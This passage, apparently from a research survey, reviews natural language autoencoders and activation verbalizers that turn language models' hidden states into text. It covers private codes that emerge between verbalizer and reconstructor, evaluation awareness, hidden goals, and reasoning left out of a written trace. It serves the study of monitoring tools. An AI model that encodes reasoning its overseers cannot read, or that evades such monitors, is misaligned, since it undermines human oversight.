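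Joint training removed text that did not help the reconstructor. When the experimenters had Claude end every description with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. The NLAs in this experiment were small and briefly trained, and their claims were much less accurate than those of the Opus 4.6 version. But the Opus 4.6 version had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, so ranking the NLAs by score would have put the most accurate one last.

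Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tests claims one at a time. He changes a single claim $c$ in a description $z$ to a false alternative, which gives $z_{\neg c}$, and measures how much the reconstruction suffers:

$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

If changing a king's name in a description makes no difference to the reconstruction, the reconstruction did not depend on the name. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims by a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Its reconstructions scored $\tilde r = 0.84$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet they depended on only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, the test recovered a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstructions, but masking the content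 words made them much worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the gist.

In small artificial worlds where Dingeto knew every fact, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard training runs. For instance, a verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to decode "mirror" as a lamp, so the reconstruction would be good even though the description was false. When Dingeto switched to a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, its reconstructions depended much less on the coded words but still depended on the true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own NLAs. When they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions remained good.

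Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study both to predict text and to let small added classifiers read chosen facts from its hidden states. In the artificial worlds, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, 44% of the words that a verbalizer reported from the text were correct, compared with 6% without the extra training. A new probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the training. When Dingeto edited descriptions to include false words while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe's AUC was still 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to chance.

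This makes a description easier to check, but only for facts the developer chose beforehand, and only in a model trained this way. Changing these hidden states barely affected the model's behaviour. The training ensures that the model encodes the chosen facts, but not that it uses them.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even if a verbalizer got every fact about the text right, its reconstruction score wouldn't show that it had explained anything. They divide a description into a part that identifies the hidden state and a part that characterises its role. For Carmen's problem, a description might be "contains 40, which the model will add to 30". The number 40 helps the reconstructor find the right vector. But the claim that the model will add 40 to 30 could be false, perhaps because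 the model gets the answer from 14 × 5, and the reconstruction might still be just as good.

They make the same objection to the findings about safety tests. Making the prompts more realistic led the descriptions to mention evaluation less often, which shows that something in the hidden states varies with how realistic the prompt is. It might represent being tested or only how artificial the prompt looks, and either would change in the same way.

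This argument is convincing about the score, but the edits to descriptions provide separate evidence. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice but question whether it is a belief about the reward. For arithmetic, we can often leave that question open. If we edit a number in the description, steer accordingly, and the answer changes to match, then the answer depends on something that represents the number.

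They also point out that such tests are hardest to run for hidden goals and deception, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) try to build tests that resemble those cases but have known answers in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. In one test, Qwen3-8B sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then another with a wrong option marked. If it answers the last question wrongly, the researchers remove that question's mark to see whether the answer changes. A judge then reads a description of the hidden state at that mark and estimates whether the mark caused the mistake.

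They also built a multilayer verbalizer, which receives hidden states from 28 layers at one position, although the reconstructor still rebuilds only the one from layer 24. It was better at revealing some words that researchers had trained models to keep secret, particularly words that were easier to read in earlier layers. In another change, they added a reward for claims that a judge could confirm. The reward made the descriptions much more accurate when it was applied briefly at the end of training, but mostly made them vague when it was applied throughout.

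None of these changes clearly improved results on the test with the misleading mark, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a hidden state may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a problem for using descriptions to find influences missing from a trace, because that usually requires knowing whether the answer would have been different without the influence.

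### Does the description add anything to the input?

A true description of a hidden state may contain only information that was already in the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information *privileged* if it comes from a model's internal states and is not available from its inputs and outputs. They tested Patchscopes and LIT, two methods older than NLAs. LIT trains a verbalizer to answer questions about hidden states. In a typical test, a method has to name a country's currency using the hidden states from a text that mentions the country. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the text and the question but no hidden states.

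| Share of correct answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary model. With hidden states from every position, this method also scored about 0.64 on average for Llama. The hidden states contained enough of the prompt for another model to answer from its own knowledge. In another experiment, the verbalizer had knowledge that the model under study lacked, and it often answered from that knowledge instead of the other model's.

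These results show that the benchmarks cannot establish privileged access. The verbalizers may still have had it, since they could match a baseline's score but reach their answers differently. NLAs need the same control. Bazzani and Mossing trained one that reads 12 neighbouring positions, and its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description scored 0.64. The full NLA scored about 0.8, so quoting the input could account for most of its score.

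Bazzani and Mossing also report a more favourable result. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the original text. The descriptions therefore gave Qwen information that it did not extract from the text when asked. That information was in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. Some of the benefit may come from the warm start, for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the descriptions. A fairer baseline would train Qwen to write the same kind of description from the text, without hidden states.

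The evidence for unwritten reasoning steps is weaker. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested whether NLAs for open models can reveal how a model solves a mathematics problem in a single pass, and concluded "possibly, but definitely not reliably". *Current activation oracles are hard to use* examines a verbalizer trained to answer questions about hidden states. When the model solved arithmetic problems without a trace, the verbalizer made up answers regardless of the problem. It also did little better than chance at predicting whether the model was about to answer A or B (AUC 0.55). But it identified neighbouring tokens in a trace better than a language model that saw the same text, so it did extract some information from the hidden states.

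### Does a model have insight into its own states?

NLAs are part of a wider debate about introspection. Lindsey (2025) added a vector for a known concept to a model's hidden states and found that the model could sometimes report the concept. This is better than asking a model how it reached an answer, because the experimenter knows which concept was added. But a vector for "ocean" may make a model more likely to write about oceans whatever the subject. A report should count as introspection only if it depends on the model recognising the state as its own, and saying the right word does not establish that.

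Šekrst and Geld describe the problem using two conditions for self-reports: the state must cause the report, and the report must be about the state. An NLA meets the first condition because the hidden state is part of the verbalizer's input. They doubt that it meets the second, because the verbalizer learned to talk about a model's states from text that another language model wrote.

They compare this with human psychology. In one well-known experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then explained why they had picked a face they had in fact rejected. Later research found, however, that people's reports drew partly on real evidence from their own decisions, and that misleading feedback affected the reports most when that evidence was weak. Psychologists also distinguish between reporting information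 people were attending to and explaining why they made a choice, which takes further inference. By analogy, a verbalizer might reliably report a 40 and still be wrong about why the model needed it.

A verbalizer is a separately trained copy of the model it describes, so it isn't introspecting in the ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as an advantage over asking the model itself. A model that answers a follow-up question can reread the whole transcript and draw new conclusions from it, and it may not be honest. They speculate that a verbalizer, which sees only one hidden state, has less opportunity to add its own conclusions. Li and colleagues' results with older verbalizers suggest that this opportunity can still be large.

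### Checking a short trace against descriptions

One advantage of short traces is that a verbalizer can describe them with less output. Describing the hidden state at each token of a 25-token trace takes about 12,500 tokens, while a 10,000-token trace would take about 5 million. A researcher could also compare descriptions from before and after a model was trained to write briefly. If the sums for Carmen's puzzles appeared in the descriptions only after they had disappeared from the text, that would suggest training had moved them into the hidden states. But the same verbalizer might not work on both versions of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model, but Dingeto found that the performance of probes fell to near chance after 1,500 further training steps, even though the information was still there.

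Suppose that a model writes only "30 + 40 = 70", and a description of one of its hidden states mentions 14 × 5. Several things could explain this even if the model did not take the shortcut:

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The verbalizer has a habit of suggesting shortcuts | Describe hidden states from problems where interventions have ruled out a shortcut |
| The hidden state encodes the question, and the verbalizer solved it | Reconstruct the question from the hidden state and have a similar model describe a solution |
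| Anyone could guess the shortcut from the question and trace | Give a similar model both texts but no hidden state |
| The wording is a private code | Paraphrase the description and use an independently trained reconstructor |
| The model encodes 14 but does not use it | Change the 14 in the hidden state and see whether the answer follows |

Reading more descriptions per trace also makes a false alarm more likely. If a verbalizer wrongly mentions a shortcut in 1% of its descriptions, and the mistakes are independent, reading 50 descriptions per trace will produce at least one false alarm in $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$ of traces. The researcher therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate for whole traces and decide in advance which tokens to read.

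If the mention of 14 × 5 passes these controls and replacing the 14 with 15 changes the answer to 75, the researcher has good evidence that the written line is incomplete. If no description includes the shortcut, the researcher learns much less. The 14 might be represented at a layer the verbalizer does not read, or it might contribute too little to the reconstruction for the verbalizer to include it. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, as training continued, the descriptions became less informative about how Qwen solved mathematics problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving.
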